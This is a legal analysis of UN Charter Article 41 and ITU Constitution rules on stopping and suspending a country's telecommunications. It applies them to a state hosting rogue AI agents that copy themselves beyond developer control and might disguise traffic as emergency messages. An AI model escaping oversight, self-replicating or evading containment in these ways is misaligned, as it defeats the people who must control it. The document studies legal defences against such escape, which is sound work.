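# Legal authority under UN Charter Article 41 and ITU rules to cut off a country's communications

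## Who can cut a country off, and which law applies

A country's communications are cut off when an outside decision ends all or most telecommunications between it and the rest of the world. The two treaties that deal with this most directly are the United Nations Charter and the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Article 41 of the Charter, in Chapter VII, allows the UN Security Council to call on member states to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" with a country, as one of several measures short of armed force. The ITU constitution also gives each member state some power to stop or suspend traffic on its own decision. Governments have argued about cut-offs for decades, and in 1970 a veto in the Council defeated a proposal to sever communications with Southern Rhodesia, the breakaway British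 colony that is now Zimbabwe.

A newer case involves rogue agents, meaning AI systems that act and copy themselves outside the control of any developer or operator. If they ran on computers in a country whose government sheltered them, tolerated them or could not stop them, other states might want to isolate that country quickly and more or less completely. Whether those states could do so lawfully depends on who controls the country's communication links and what the states propose to do to those links.

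### What connects a country, and who runs it

Most international traffic travels through fibre-optic cables on the seabed. *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) counts 607 systems in service in September 2026 and 102 planned, excluding those that serve only governments or research networks. Nearly every country with a coastline has at least one cable, according to *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* by TeleGeography, the research firm that keeps the count. Overland cables connect neighbouring countries, and satellites reach places without fibre.

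Satellites carry very little compared with cables. TeleGeography cites US government statistics that put them at 0.37% of US international capacity, and *Achieving Depth* (Kavanagh, Franken and He, 2025) judged that even the new low-orbit constellations cannot match the capacity of cables. But those comparisons concern capacity for whole economies, and a group of software agents exchanging instructions with copies abroad might need only a tiny fraction of that. An order that covered only cables would probably let such traffic through.

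Private companies own and operate most subsea cables, according to *Achieving Depth*, a notice from the Irish institute IIEA for a talk by Kavanagh. Telecom carriers traditionally built the cables in consortia. In the late 1990s entrepreneurs began laying private cables and selling the capacity, and in recent years Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have become major investors. A single system can also fall under several jurisdictions. Apollo, a transatlantic system of the British company Vodafone, connects the United States, France and the United Kingdom, so at least three governments could give orders about some part of it.

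A cable is useful only once the networks at its ends agree to exchange traffic, and those agreements are private contracts. In *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements*, Woodcock and Adhikari (2011) report that every agreement they knew of that specified a governing law used the law of one of the two carriers' countries. The survey is fifteen years old, but if the pattern still holds, a country whose carriers deal with partners in thirty others could have contracts under as many as thirty-one national laws.

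A government that wants to cut off its own country may have a much easier job, and Iran is the clearest example. According to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026), two Iranian institutions run the main international gateways, and domestic operators depend on one of them, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, for their foreign connections. That company can set its routers to discard traffic at the border, which cuts off networks across the country from the world almost simultaneously, without any action on their part. A domestic network keeps government and critical services running during the shutdown. This matters for rogue agents too, because a country's computers can go on working and communicating with each other after it loses its foreign links.

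Unless foreign governments break into a country's gateways or destroy them, they can cut it off only by each ordering the operators under its own jurisdiction to stop carrying its traffic. A few governments acting together might not be enough. TeleGeography estimates that cables suffer roughly 200 faults a year, which the public rarely notices because operators spread their capacity over several cables and shift traffic when one fails. They could do much the same if only some foreign operators stopped service. One neighbour that continued to carry transit, meaning traffic that crosses its networks on the way between two other countries, could keep the target connected, if slowly. A small island with a single cable would be easier to isolate, but effectively cutting off a large country with many land borders and commercial partners would require dozens of states to give compatible orders at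 about the same time.

### The Security Council and the ITU

The United Nations Security Council is the only international body that can require nearly every state to cut off a country's communications. UN members have given it primary responsibility for keeping international peace, and under Article 25 of the UN Charter they agree "to accept and carry out" its decisions. Under Chapter V, the Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any permanent member can veto a substantive decision. The Council must be able to function continuously, so every member is represented at UN headquarters at all times, and in principle it could meet within hours of an emergency.

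The Council's powers of coercion are in Chapter VII. The Council first determines under Article 39 whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then choose measures under Article 41 that do not involve armed force, including a complete or partial interruption of communications. If it considers that such measures would be inadequate or have proved so, it may take action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42.

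The Security Council does not run communications networks, so it would need member states to carry out a cut-off. Under Article 48, the Council determines whether all members or only some must carry out its decisions, which they do directly and through the international agencies to which they belong. For a cut-off, it could presumably address every member or only the states whose operators have links to the target country. Either way, the order would have to go through a national government before it reached a cable company.

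The ITU is a treaty organization that joined the UN system in 1949 and counts 194 member states. Companies can also join, which the ITU describes as unique among UN agencies. Its work is mostly cooperative and technical. It allocates radio frequencies, registers the frequencies and satellite positions that countries use, and promotes common standards so that equipment in different countries can work together. Its highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. The latest one ended in Doha on 27 November 2026, with 179 member states attending and 158 signing the final documents, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

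The extent of the ITU's role in the internet is disputed. Before the Doha conference, governments submitted proposals on internet-based networks, the security of the domain name system and internet identifiers. The Internet Society, a non-profit, opposed extending the ITU's remit into areas that other institutions already manage. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how delegates had settled these proposals. The ITU's constitution is the main treaty on telecommunications between states, but that does not establish that the organization runs the internet or could disconnect anyone from it.

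The ITU constitution sets out rights and duties for states. In its preamble, the members recognize each state's sovereign right to regulate its own telecommunications. Article 6 requires them to make the operators they authorize for international service observe the treaty. ITU law therefore applies to a cable company much as a Security Council order would, through the government that licenses it.

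### Three legal questions

People who talk about "disconnecting" a country can mean quite different acts, and an argument that justifies one of them may do nothing for another. Three questions need separate answers:

1. May a state close its own links to the target country?
2. Must it close them?
3. May anyone disable links inside the target country?

A state can close its own links by, for example, telling a company to shut down equipment at a cable station on its coast, or forbidding its carriers to exchange traffic with the target's carriers. It starts from a fairly strong legal position because it is regulating operators on its own territory. The ITU's rules on stoppage and suspension set out when a state may interrupt international traffic and whom it must notify. Other commitments, such as human rights treaties, could still restrict what it does.

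A government that has the right to close its links to a country can still leave them open if it values the trade or doubts the danger, unless some further obligation requires it to act. A binding Security Council decision would remove that choice, which is the main thing Article 41 could add. This would make a large practical difference because traffic can be rerouted. Thirty states might close their links and achieve little if one neighbour with good cables keeps its own open.

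A state's right to regulate its own operators does not extend to disabling links inside the target country. A military unit that hacks a foreign state's gateway routers or bombs its cable stations is interfering on that state's territory. The acting state would need a separate justification, such as the target's consent, a Security Council authorization or self-defence, and the act's legality may depend on whether it counts as a use of force.

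Some cases are hard to classify. If a government orders one of its satellite companies to stop serving customers in the target country, it has acted on its own operator, even though the effect appears abroad. If the same government jams the satellite signal over the target country, it interferes with radio service there. One of the ITU's listed tasks is to coordinate efforts to eliminate harmful interference between the radio stations of different countries, so jamming conflicts with the ITU's purposes in a way that closing a commercial account does not.

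### A country that hosts rogue agents

The country on whose territory the rogue agents run is the host state. It could be in one of three positions.

A complicit host state shelters the agents. It might give them computers, electricity or legal protection because they earn it money or attack its enemies. An unwilling host state knows about the agents and could act against them but does not, perhaps because it distrusts foreign evidence or fears the cost of shutting down its own data centres. An unable host state wants to remove the agents but cannot, perhaps because it lacks the expertise or because they run in a region the government does not control.

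Outsiders may not know which of these they face, and a complicit government has every reason to claim that it is merely unable. A related difficulty arose in an exercise run by RAND, a US research organization, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) reports that working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping international responses. This is also necessary in law, since a state's responsibility depends heavily on what it did, knew and could have done.

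The purpose of a cut-off also depends on the host state's position. Closing the links could contain the agents by stopping them from copying themselves to computers abroad, attacking foreign systems, or earning money to rent more computing power. It could also put pressure on the government, which would lose much of its trade and banking along with its communications. Pressure makes sense against a complicit or unwilling government, because it can give in. A government that is unable to act has nothing to concede, so only containment could justify isolating it. Such a government might even agree to the measure, or close its own gateways as Iran did, which would remove much of the legal difficulty.

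A cut-off would only partly contain the agents. Those inside the host state would keep running, as Iran's domestic services did, and the cut-off would not reach copies that had already left. It would also disconnect the population. These limits matter legally because anyone who defends a cut-off as necessary has to show that it would do some good.

Researchers have begun to study related ideas. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer explored three technical ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and specialized AI tools. Vermeer deliberately limited the analysis to options with global reach that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. This left out more localized options, which would include isolating a single host state. Isolating a state would also usually require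 the cooperation of many governments, which is why the legal question comes up so early.

States wrote the relevant law for other purposes, without considering software that might operate without any government behind it. The Charter's drafters, in 1945, had telegraphs and radio in mind and were thinking about governments that threaten or attack their neighbours. The ITU's founding aims favour connection, and its members undertake to extend the benefits of new telecommunication technologies "to all the world's inhabitants".

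De Souza Dias (2021), in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, found widespread agreement among states that the whole Charter applies to information and communications technology. De Souza Dias argued that several kinds of cyber incident could amount to threats to the peace, and noted that the Council has already used its powers on problems as varied as terrorism, refugee crises and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But De Souza Dias acknowledged that the Charter, UN practice and academic writing offer little guidance on using those powers against cyber incidents. The Council held its first formal open debate on cybersecurity only in June 2021. The incidents De Souza Dias considered, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals and attempts to steal vaccine research, were also carried out by people. With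 rogue agents, there may be no person or government to order to stop, and the Council would have to decide what it could demand of the state where the computers are located.

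## Article 41 of the UN Charter: what the communications clause allows

The first sentence of Article 41 gives the Security Council power to decide on measures "not involving the use of armed force" and to call on UN members to apply them. Under the second, these measures may include breaking off diplomatic and economic relations, stopping rail, sea and air traffic, and interrupting the post, the telegraph, radio "and other means of communication". The interruption may be "complete or partial". Apart from the finding that Article 39 requires first, the text contains almost no conditions. It sets no time limit or standard of proof, and it does not specify that the target must be a state.

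### The wording

The words "may decide" mean that the Council has no duty to impose any of the listed measures and can pick a severe one without first trying a mild one. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which the Council had created, held that the choice of measures is the Council's to make because it requires political judgement about complex and changing situations. A government would therefore struggle to argue that a cut-off was unlawful merely because freezing bank accounts might have worked as well.

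"Call upon" is less clear. In most Council resolutions the phrase introduces a request, which members may ignore. But *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter in a book on the Council and international law, notes that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has accepted that it can also introduce a binding decision, and that the Council used it in 1966 to authorize force. A government that did not want to lose its cable traffic could read "calls upon all states to interrupt communications" as advice and cite many past resolutions in support. To rule out that reading, the Council would write that it "decides" that all states "shall" interrupt communications.

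Measures under Article 41 are meant "to give effect to" the Council's decisions. On a narrow reading, the Council must first demand something of the target and may then use Article 41 to enforce the demand. This would be a problem where the host state cannot act against rogue agents, since it could not comply with a demand to remove them. However, the Council has not limited itself to enforcing demands. It has used Article 41 to set up criminal tribunals, and after the attacks of September 2001 it required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, whether or not that state had done anything wrong. The Council could probably also order a cut-off simply to contain a danger.

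The phrase "complete or partial" lets the Council choose how much to interrupt, and the text does not require it to prefer a partial interruption to a complete one. A partial interruption could mean closing certain routes, or blocking traffic from particular data centres while telephone calls continue. The Council has partially interrupted air travel, which is in the same list. In 1992 it banned flights to and from Libya, except those it approved on humanitarian grounds, after Libya refused to surrender two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

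Article 41 does not require the Council to set an end date, although the word "interruption" suggests that communications will eventually resume. Article 40 does provide for temporary measures, allowing the Council to ask the parties to comply with "provisional measures" while it considers what to do next. The Council has mostly used Article 40 for ceasefires and troop withdrawals, as in 1948, when it ordered a ceasefire in Jerusalem to take effect within 24 hours. It could perhaps use the same article to make a host state disconnect a suspected data centre for a few days while investigators examined the evidence.

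### From the League of Nations to San Francisco

The idea of isolating a country by treaty is older than the UN. Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, written in 1919, applied to any member that went to war in breach of its promises to settle disputes peacefully. The other members undertook "immediately" to sever trade and financial relations with that state, to prohibit all "intercourse" between their nationals and its nationals, and to prevent such dealings between its nationals and those of countries outside the League. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a legal article on the Covenant, described this as the first step under an international agreement towards using economic pressure to keep the peace.

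"Intercourse" covered dealings of every kind, and would naturally have included letters and telegrams. But the League's members, though ready to stop trade with an aggressor, hesitated to stop its mail. Their 1921 guidance on applying Article 16 provided for "special regulations" on correspondence and other communication, which implies control more than a total ban. They also wanted humanitarian relations to continue, and they treated cutting off a population's food as an extreme measure.

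A more basic weakness of Article 16 was that nobody could enforce it. The duty to act was automatic on paper, but the League's Council could not impose binding measures, and in practice each member judged for itself whether a breach had occurred. The main test came when Italy invaded Ethiopia. Members of the Council found on 7 October 1935 that Italy had violated the Covenant, and sanctions followed, according to the US State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. The sanctions covered arms, loans and part of Italy's trade, but not its communications. Italy occupied Ethiopia anyway, and the sanctions ended in July 1936.

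American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the first plan for the UN in 1944, at the Dumbarton Oaks estate in Washington. They replaced the Covenant's automatic duty with a decision by the Security Council. They also replaced "intercourse" with a list of channels, from railways to radio, in nearly the words that the Charter has now. The Covenant restricted who could deal with whom, whereas the Charter's clause covers the means they use. That suits a modern cut-off fairly well, because a government can shut a cable station without working out who sent each message.

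If rogue agents were spreading by the hour, the Charter's drafting history would not prevent the Council from ordering a cut-off at its first meeting. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which completed the Charter, the delegates accepted Article 40 on the understanding that the Council need not follow any fixed order and could move at once to enforcement. The drafting committee did expect the Council to meet a mere threat to the peace with provisional measures, and to go on to Articles 41 and 42 if an actual breach of the peace or act of aggression followed, but the Council has never worked this way.

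### Does "other means of communication" include the internet?

The internet is a means of communication in the ordinary sense of the words. A lawyer could argue that Article 41's phrase "other means of communication" still excludes it, under the rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as those before them. But the list runs from rail to radio, and about the only thing its items share is that they connect one place with another, which the internet also does. The internet also sends coded signals by radio and through undersea cables, as telegraph systems did in 1945, so much of it might count as "telegraphic" or "radio" communication even without the general phrase.

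A better objection is that the internet now does much more than carry messages. People abroad may rely on it to run payment systems, hospital software or industrial machinery, and the drafters never contemplated that ending communications would switch those off. This is a good reason for the Council to be careful about what it orders. It is a weaker argument about what the text means, because Article 41 also permits the interruption of economic relations, which already covers much of what people do online.

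International courts have generally read broad treaty terms to cover later developments. In 2009 the ICJ considered whether Costa Rica's right under an 1858 treaty to navigate a river for purposes of "commerce" covered tourism, which hardly existed there when the parties signed. It held that when states use generic terms in a treaty of indefinite duration, the normal presumption is that they expected the meaning to evolve. The Charter is such a treaty, and "other means of communication" is a very generic term. De Souza Dias draws a similar conclusion from the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges said that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. On that view, a Charter rule covers new technology unless states have expressly excluded it.

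Drafters use phrases beginning with "other" because they cannot list everything. Some lawyers would object that states agreed in 1945 to give the Council certain powers and that reinterpretation should not enlarge them. That concern is serious where a court reads a new power into old words, but it has less force against a phrase of this kind.

*Tadić* makes most of this debate unnecessary. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the Council had no authority to create the tribunal trying him, since Article 41 mentions nothing like a court. The Appeals Chamber held that the listed measures are only examples and that the article excludes only the use of force. If the Council can establish a criminal court under Article 41, it can surely order states to close internet links, whether or not these count as "means of communication". The wording still helps politically, because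 it shows that the UN's founders considered isolating a country legitimate.

The Tallinn Manual, the best-known study of how international law applies to cyber operations, supports this reading. After the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought experts together over several years to give their views on the law (Jensen, 2018, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*). The manual is therefore evidence of what specialists think and does not bind governments. Its rule on the Security Council is Rule 18 in the first edition and Rule 76 in the second. Under the first edition's wording, once the Council has made a finding under Article 39, it may authorize "non-forceful measures, including cyber operations", and may turn to forceful measures if it considers non-forceful measures inadequate.

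The rule does not mention cutting a country off, but the experts concluded in their commentary that the communications clause and the Council's wide discretion confirm that the Council may completely or partly interrupt cyber communications with a state or a non-state actor. They also expected that governments would need domestic laws or regulations to make internet providers comply.

People at the UN considered such a step in one early case, against the Angolan rebel movement UNITA. *Letter dated 10 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Angola* (Gaspar Martins, 2001) passed on a request from Angola's foreign minister for new measures against UNITA "in the area of telecommunications", expressly under Article 41. Two days later, a report by the UN's sanctions monitors raised the possibility of interrupting UNITA's internet connections. According to Angola Peace Monitor (2001),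 a campaign group's newsletter, UNITA was already under an arms and fuel embargo, a travel ban on its senior officials, an asset freeze and a ban on its diamonds. The monitors found that it still had a good radio network and could exchange coded messages, and that its representatives in Europe and the United States had stepped up their propaganda.

The Council had the monitors' report when it voted on 19 October, according to a United Nations press release. But it extended the monitoring and did not order any telecommunications measure. It asked its sanctions committee to examine the monitors' recommendations, according to a United Nations (2002) report on the committee's work. The episode is only a modest precedent, since the Council took no decision on telecommunications. The target was also a rebel group, whose foreign contacts would have been much easier to separate from other people's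 than the traffic of a whole country. Still, it shows that a government and a UN body were reading Article 41 this way as early as 2001.

### How an order would bind states

Article 25 requires all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that voted against them, members without a seat on the Council, and the target state. The Council could therefore order the target state to close its own gateways, and order all other members to close the links at their end in case it refused. The Council gave a target state this kind of order when it required Libya to surrender the Lockerbie suspects.

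Article 48 lets the Security Council direct an order to all UN members or only some. A general order would be safer, because if the Council named only the states with direct links to the host, operators could reroute traffic through other countries. Members must also act through the international agencies to which they belong, so governments could not, for example, use their votes in the ITU to obstruct the measure. This duty falls on the members, so it would not turn the ITU into an enforcement agency.

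A state ordered to sever communications may well have promised in other treaties to maintain them. Under Article 103, if members' Charter duties conflict with their duties under any other international agreement, "their obligations under the present Charter shall prevail". The ICJ applied this rule in 1992, when Libya asked it for protection against pressure from Britain and the United States to hand over two suspects. Libya argued that a 1971 convention on aviation safety entitled it to try the suspects itself, but the Council had meanwhile ordered it to hand them over. The judges declined to intervene because, on a first view, the Council's decision was binding under Article 25 and prevailed over the convention under Article 103.

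The same logic would apply to the ITU constitution. If the Council ordered a complete interruption, a member could not refuse by arguing that ITU rules required it to keep a service running, and the host state could not treat the interruption as a breach of those rules. The order would also override trade agreements and treaties between neighbours on shared cables.

Article 103 applies only to conflicts between obligations. If the Council merely recommended a cut-off, a state that followed the recommendation would be acting by choice and might still have to justify itself under the ITU constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 103 covers resolutions that authorize states to act without requiring them to. Article 103 also does not cover private contracts, such as those between network operators, because they are not international agreements. A government would have to override them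 through its own law.

### Where Article 41 ends and Article 42 begins

Article 41 covers measures that don't involve armed force, while Article 42 covers armed force, including blockades. The Council may turn to Article 42 as soon as it judges that Article 41 measures would be inadequate, so it need not try a communications cut-off first. Under Article 41, the Council can require every member to cut its links with the target country, but it has no practical way to require members to fight, because they never concluded the agreements under which they were to supply it with troops. Instead, it authorizes willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary measures" or similar wording.

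Article 41 clearly covers a state closing its own links with the target, however much this damages the target's economy. It also clearly covers a satellite company that stops serving the host state on its own government's orders. Delegates at San Francisco rejected a proposal to treat economic coercion as a use of force, and the UN's members took the same position when they negotiated a declaration on friendly relations between states in 1970.

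The Council would have to authorize cutting a cable at sea under Article 42 rather than Article 41. The Tallinn experts regarded acts that damage or destroy objects as unambiguous uses of force, at least above a trivial level, and a warship that severs another country's cable does such damage. Cutting a cable is also comparable to a blockade. States that boycott a country stop trading with it themselves, while states that blockade it also send ships to stop others from trading with it. A navy that cuts a cable likewise stops traffic that a third country may still want to carry.

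Jamming is harder to classify. It stops other people's communications, as a blockade does, but it usually damages nothing and ends when the transmitter is switched off. For cyber operations, the Tallinn Manual proposes asking whether the "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. It lists eight factors that governments would probably weigh. Severity is the most important, and the others include how directly the harm follows, how far the operation intrudes into the target's systems and whether it has a military character. By that test, jamming a few satellite terminals for an afternoon would probably not be a use of force, but using military aircraft to jam all satellite service over a country for weeks, with hospitals and emergency services among the users, might well be.

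Operations inside the host state's networks raise similar doubts. Malware that permanently destroys routers looks like force because it damages objects. An intruder could instead change the routers' settings so that they discard foreign traffic. The whole country would lose its connections, but the change is reversible and damages nothing, and states have not settled whether it counts as force. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, part of an online guide to cyber law from the centre that hosted the Tallinn process, reports that Italy and some other countries do not rule out treating the interruption of essential services as force even without physical damage.

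If such an intrusion stays below the threshold of force, the Council could probably authorize it under Article 41, since the article's examples are not exhaustive. Without authorization, entering the host's systems and shutting down its gateways could violate its sovereignty or the ban on intervention in its affairs. Article 2(7) of the Charter, which keeps the UN out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. But the resolution would have to provide for the intrusion. An order to "interrupt communications" applies to the links each government controls, and a government could not fairly read it as permission to hack or bomb the links at the other end.

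### The limits on the Council, and who can enforce them

The Charter restricts these broad powers. Article 24(2) requires the Council to act "in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations". Those purposes include promoting respect for human rights, which a critic of a cut-off would invoke on behalf of the population, and taking effective collective measures against threats to the peace, which the Council would claim to be doing. The wording of Article 1 helps the Council somewhat, because it requires respect for "the principles of justice and international law" in the peaceful settlement of disputes but not in collective measures. A challenge based on Article 24(2) alone would probably succeed only against a measure with no plausible connection to peace.

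Peremptory norms are a firmer limit. These are the few rules, such as the prohibitions of genocide, torture and slavery, that no treaty can set aside. According to *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, it is widely held that they bind the Council too, and the Tallinn experts agreed. Internet access is not protected by a peremptory norm, and human rights treaties allow governments to restrict even freedom of expression for security reasons. A cut-off would therefore not violate a peremptory norm merely by stopping a country's communications. The argument for a violation would be stronger if the Council knew that the measure was killing large numbers of people and kept it in place, but there is no settled law on the point.

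It is more doubtful whether ordinary human rights law limits the Council. Judges have often avoided the question by presuming that the Council did not intend to violate it, and De Souza Dias relies on the same presumption. The European Court of Human Rights applied it in *Al-Dulimi* (2016), which concerned an Iraqi businessman whose assets Switzerland had frozen because his name was on a UN list. The Swiss courts had refused to examine whether he belonged on the list, saying the Council's decision left them no choice. The European court held that they should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary, because nothing in the resolution clearly excluded such a check. If European judges took the same approach to a communications cut-off, they would read a vaguely worded order as leaving room for rights, for instance by allowing emergency calls, but they would have much less room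 for interpretation if the order explicitly required complete interruption.

The European Union's highest court took a different approach in *Kadi* in 2008. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on the Security Council's list of suspected associates of al-Qaida, and the EU had frozen his funds by regulation without showing him the evidence or letting him answer it. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It added that its judgment did not challenge the primacy of the Security Council's resolution in international law. The EU's members therefore remained bound by the resolution even though the EU regulation implementing it was invalid as applied to Kadi.

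A cut-off could easily put a government in the uncomfortable position of being bound by a Council order that a court prevents it from carrying out. Suppose a company in Europe persuaded a court to strike down the regulation that closed its links to the host state. Traffic would resume, and the member states would be in breach of the Council's order, which would remain valid. Kadi's case concerned accusations against one man, and a court might show more restraint towards an emergency measure against a whole country. But such a measure would also give millions of people who had done nothing wrong reason to complain.

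No court has a general power to annul a Council resolution. In its 1971 case on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the ICJ said that it does not review the decisions of other UN organs, but it still considered objections to the validity of the resolutions before it. The judges in *Tadić* went furthest, insisting that the Council is subject to law and examining whether it had acted lawfully in creating their own tribunal. They concluded that it had. The tribunal for Rwanda faced much the same challenge but held that only the Council could determine whether it was justified in acting under Chapter VII. A host state would have no obvious place to bring a case. At most, it could sue another government under a treaty and hope that the legality of the cut-off arose in that case, as Libya tried to do.

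Some writers conclude that a state may lawfully refuse to carry out a resolution that it judges to exceed the Council's powers. Members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference took this position in the 1990s over the arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia, which they considered illegal because it prevented Bosnia from defending itself. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* rejects this position for binding measures under Article 41. It treats the Council's later improvements, such as narrower sanctions and an ombudsperson for people on the al-Qaida list, as political concessions that the law did not require. This seems the safer reading of Articles 25 and 103, since a duty that each state could cancel by declaring it unlawful would have little force. But under this reading, the law offers little remedy when the Council exceeds its powers.

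The Council depends on governments to carry out its orders, and they have sometimes used this to change its decisions. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial of the Lockerbie suspects in a third country. It also said that members would immediately start ignoring the sanctions where these hindered religious duties or responses to humanitarian emergencies. Britain and the United States agreed to a trial by a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and Libya handed over the two men.

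## The ITU Constitution: each state's right to stop and suspend telecommunications

Under the ITU constitution, a member state can interrupt its own international traffic without waiting for the Security Council, which is important if a veto blocks the Council. The constitution provides two powers for this, both eighty years older than the UN. Article 34 allows stoppage, which means blocking particular private messages or communications that look dangerous or break the state's laws. Article 35 allows suspension, which means halting international service altogether or on certain routes, and the state does not have to give a reason.

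### Stoppage, from telegrams to internet traffic

In 1865 twenty mostly European states signed the first International Telegraph Convention in Paris. They recognized everyone's right to correspond by international telegraph but kept two powers for themselves. Each state could stop a private telegram that appeared dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Each could also suspend the international service indefinitely, generally or only on certain lines, if it told the other governments at once. The St Petersburg convention of 1875 repeated these powers in its Articles 7 and 8, and every revision since has kept them. Governments used them heavily in the two world wars to censor telegrams and close routes.

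Article 34 of the present constitution still begins with telegrams. A state that stops one must immediately notify the office that sent it, unless the notice itself might endanger security. The second paragraph lets states cut off "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds, without having to notify anyone. The constitution defines telecommunication as any transmission of signals or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or optical systems, which plainly includes internet traffic. Article 34 therefore permits a government to block a foreign website, provided its national law allows it.

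This article would fairly easily cover the traffic of rogue agents. A communication need only "appear dangerous", so a government could probably block all the addresses of a suspect data centre on evidence that would not satisfy a criminal court. The article applies to "private" communications, and the constitution defines private telegrams as those that are not government or service telegrams. If the same test applies to other traffic, then even if the agents act for nobody, their messages are private.

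The right to stop communications under Article 34 does not extend to government communications, which include messages from ministers, military commanders and diplomats, so it would not justify blocking a complicit government's own traffic. It also applies only to communications that appear dangerous, and most messages from any country are harmless. A state that used Article 34 to block everything from the host state, including its hospitals' email, would in effect be suspending service while avoiding the notice that Article 35 requires.

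### Suspension

Article 35 allows a state to suspend the international service generally, or only for "certain relations", meaning its exchange of traffic with particular countries, or only for certain kinds of correspondence. The power covers outgoing, incoming and transit traffic. The article lists no permitted grounds, sets no time limit and does not require the state to show that a milder measure would have failed. The only condition is that the state "immediately notifies such action" to every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General.

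The state can give this notice after it suspends service. A government could close its links at midnight and send the notice a few minutes later, which would suit an emergency in which agents were copying themselves abroad. The International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that supplements the constitution, also require the state to report the return to normal service.

The legal effect of suspending service without notice is less clear. The words "provided that" suggest that notice is a condition of the right to suspend. If so, a suspension without notice is unlawful, and the target could treat it as a breach of the general duty to keep channels open. Alternatively, the suspension is lawful and the failure to notify is a separate, minor breach. The first reading is closer to the text, but late notice would presumably make the suspension lawful from then on, so the difference would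 rarely matter for long.

The Tallinn Manual treats these old telegraph rules as applying to the internet. Rule 62 of the second edition provides that a state may suspend international cyber communication services within its territory, partly or fully, if it immediately notifies other states. It also allows a state to stop private communications on grounds that follow Article 34. Because the suspension rule is limited to services "within its territory", it supports a government that shuts down a cable station on its own coast, but not one that wants to disable a router in the host state.

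### Duties that remain

Several other articles qualify these rights, but none removes them. Article 33 recognizes the public's right to use the international service and requires the same charges and safeguards for all users in each category of correspondence. Article 35 expressly allows a state to suspend service with some countries and not others, so people in the host state would have a weak argument that singling out their country violates this equality.

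Those people would also have trouble recovering their losses, because under Article 36 member states accept no responsibility towards users of international services, "particularly as regards claims for damages". A business that lost its customers abroad might still sue its telecom company under their contract, depending on national law. Article 36 mentions only users, so it does not protect one state from another's claims.

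Under Article 38, members must take the steps needed to provide channels for "rapid and uninterrupted" international traffic, and must safeguard the channels and installations within their jurisdiction. A government can reconcile this with a suspension by switching equipment off and leaving it intact. Cutting a cable would be much harder to defend, even in the government's own waters, because the repair may take longer than the suspension. In the same article, members recognize the need for practical measures to prevent electrical installations from disrupting telecommunication installations in other countries. The drafters were probably thinking of stray interference from machinery. A host state whose gateways had been hacked might cite this provision, but the phrase "recognize the necessity" is a weak basis for a claim.

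Emergency messages have stronger protection. Article 40 gives absolute priority to communications concerning safety of life and to exceptionally urgent epidemic messages of the World Health Organization. The 2012 version of the Regulations also entitles safety-of-life messages to transmission "as of right", and Article 46 of the constitution obliges radio stations to accept distress calls whatever their origin. These two provisions weaken the objection a state could make that priority only determines the order of messages and so doesn't apply once service is suspended. A suspending state would be safest keeping a narrow emergency channel open, even though Article 35 contains no explicit exception for one. The channel would need close supervision, because agents could try to disguise their traffic as emergency messages.

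Article 48 leaves states "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", and a government that jammed the host state's satellite links with military transmitters would surely invoke it. But military stations must still, so far as possible, observe the rules on preventing harmful interference, and Article 45 forbids all stations to cause such interference, "whatever their purpose". Deliberate jamming is hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent interference where possible. Article 48 also covers only radio, so a navy could not rely on it to justify interfering with a cable.

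### An example: three states suspend service with a host state

Suppose rogue agents are running in state H. One of H's two undersea cables lands in state A and the other in state B. A land cable through state C connects H with D, a friendly state and H's main trading partner. All five states are ITU members. A and C suspend all service with H, while B suspends data traffic but still carries telephone calls. C also stops carrying traffic between H and D.

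| State | What it suspends | What it must notify |
|---|---|---|
| A | All traffic with H | Suspension of the A–H relation, incoming and outgoing |
| B | Data traffic with H | Suspension of one kind of correspondence on the B–H relation |
| C | All traffic with H, and transit between H and D | Suspension of the C–H relation and of transit to and from H |

Each government sends its notice to the Secretary-General, who passes it to every other member, including H and D. The constitution does not specify how detailed the notice must be, but if C mentioned only the C–H relation, its suspension of transit would go unreported. A's notice must also cover transit if H's cable to A carries traffic that continues to other countries, because closing the cable station stops that traffic too. When service resumes, all three governments must report that as well.

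H has little to complain about under ITU law if the notices were prompt and complete. It cannot claim compensation for lost trade just because the others suspended service, since the ITU Constitution gives them that right. If C never reported the suspension of transit, H could claim a breach, but the damage from the missing notice might be a few hours' delay in finding another route. H would have a better case if C had blocked distress calls or destroyed the land cable.

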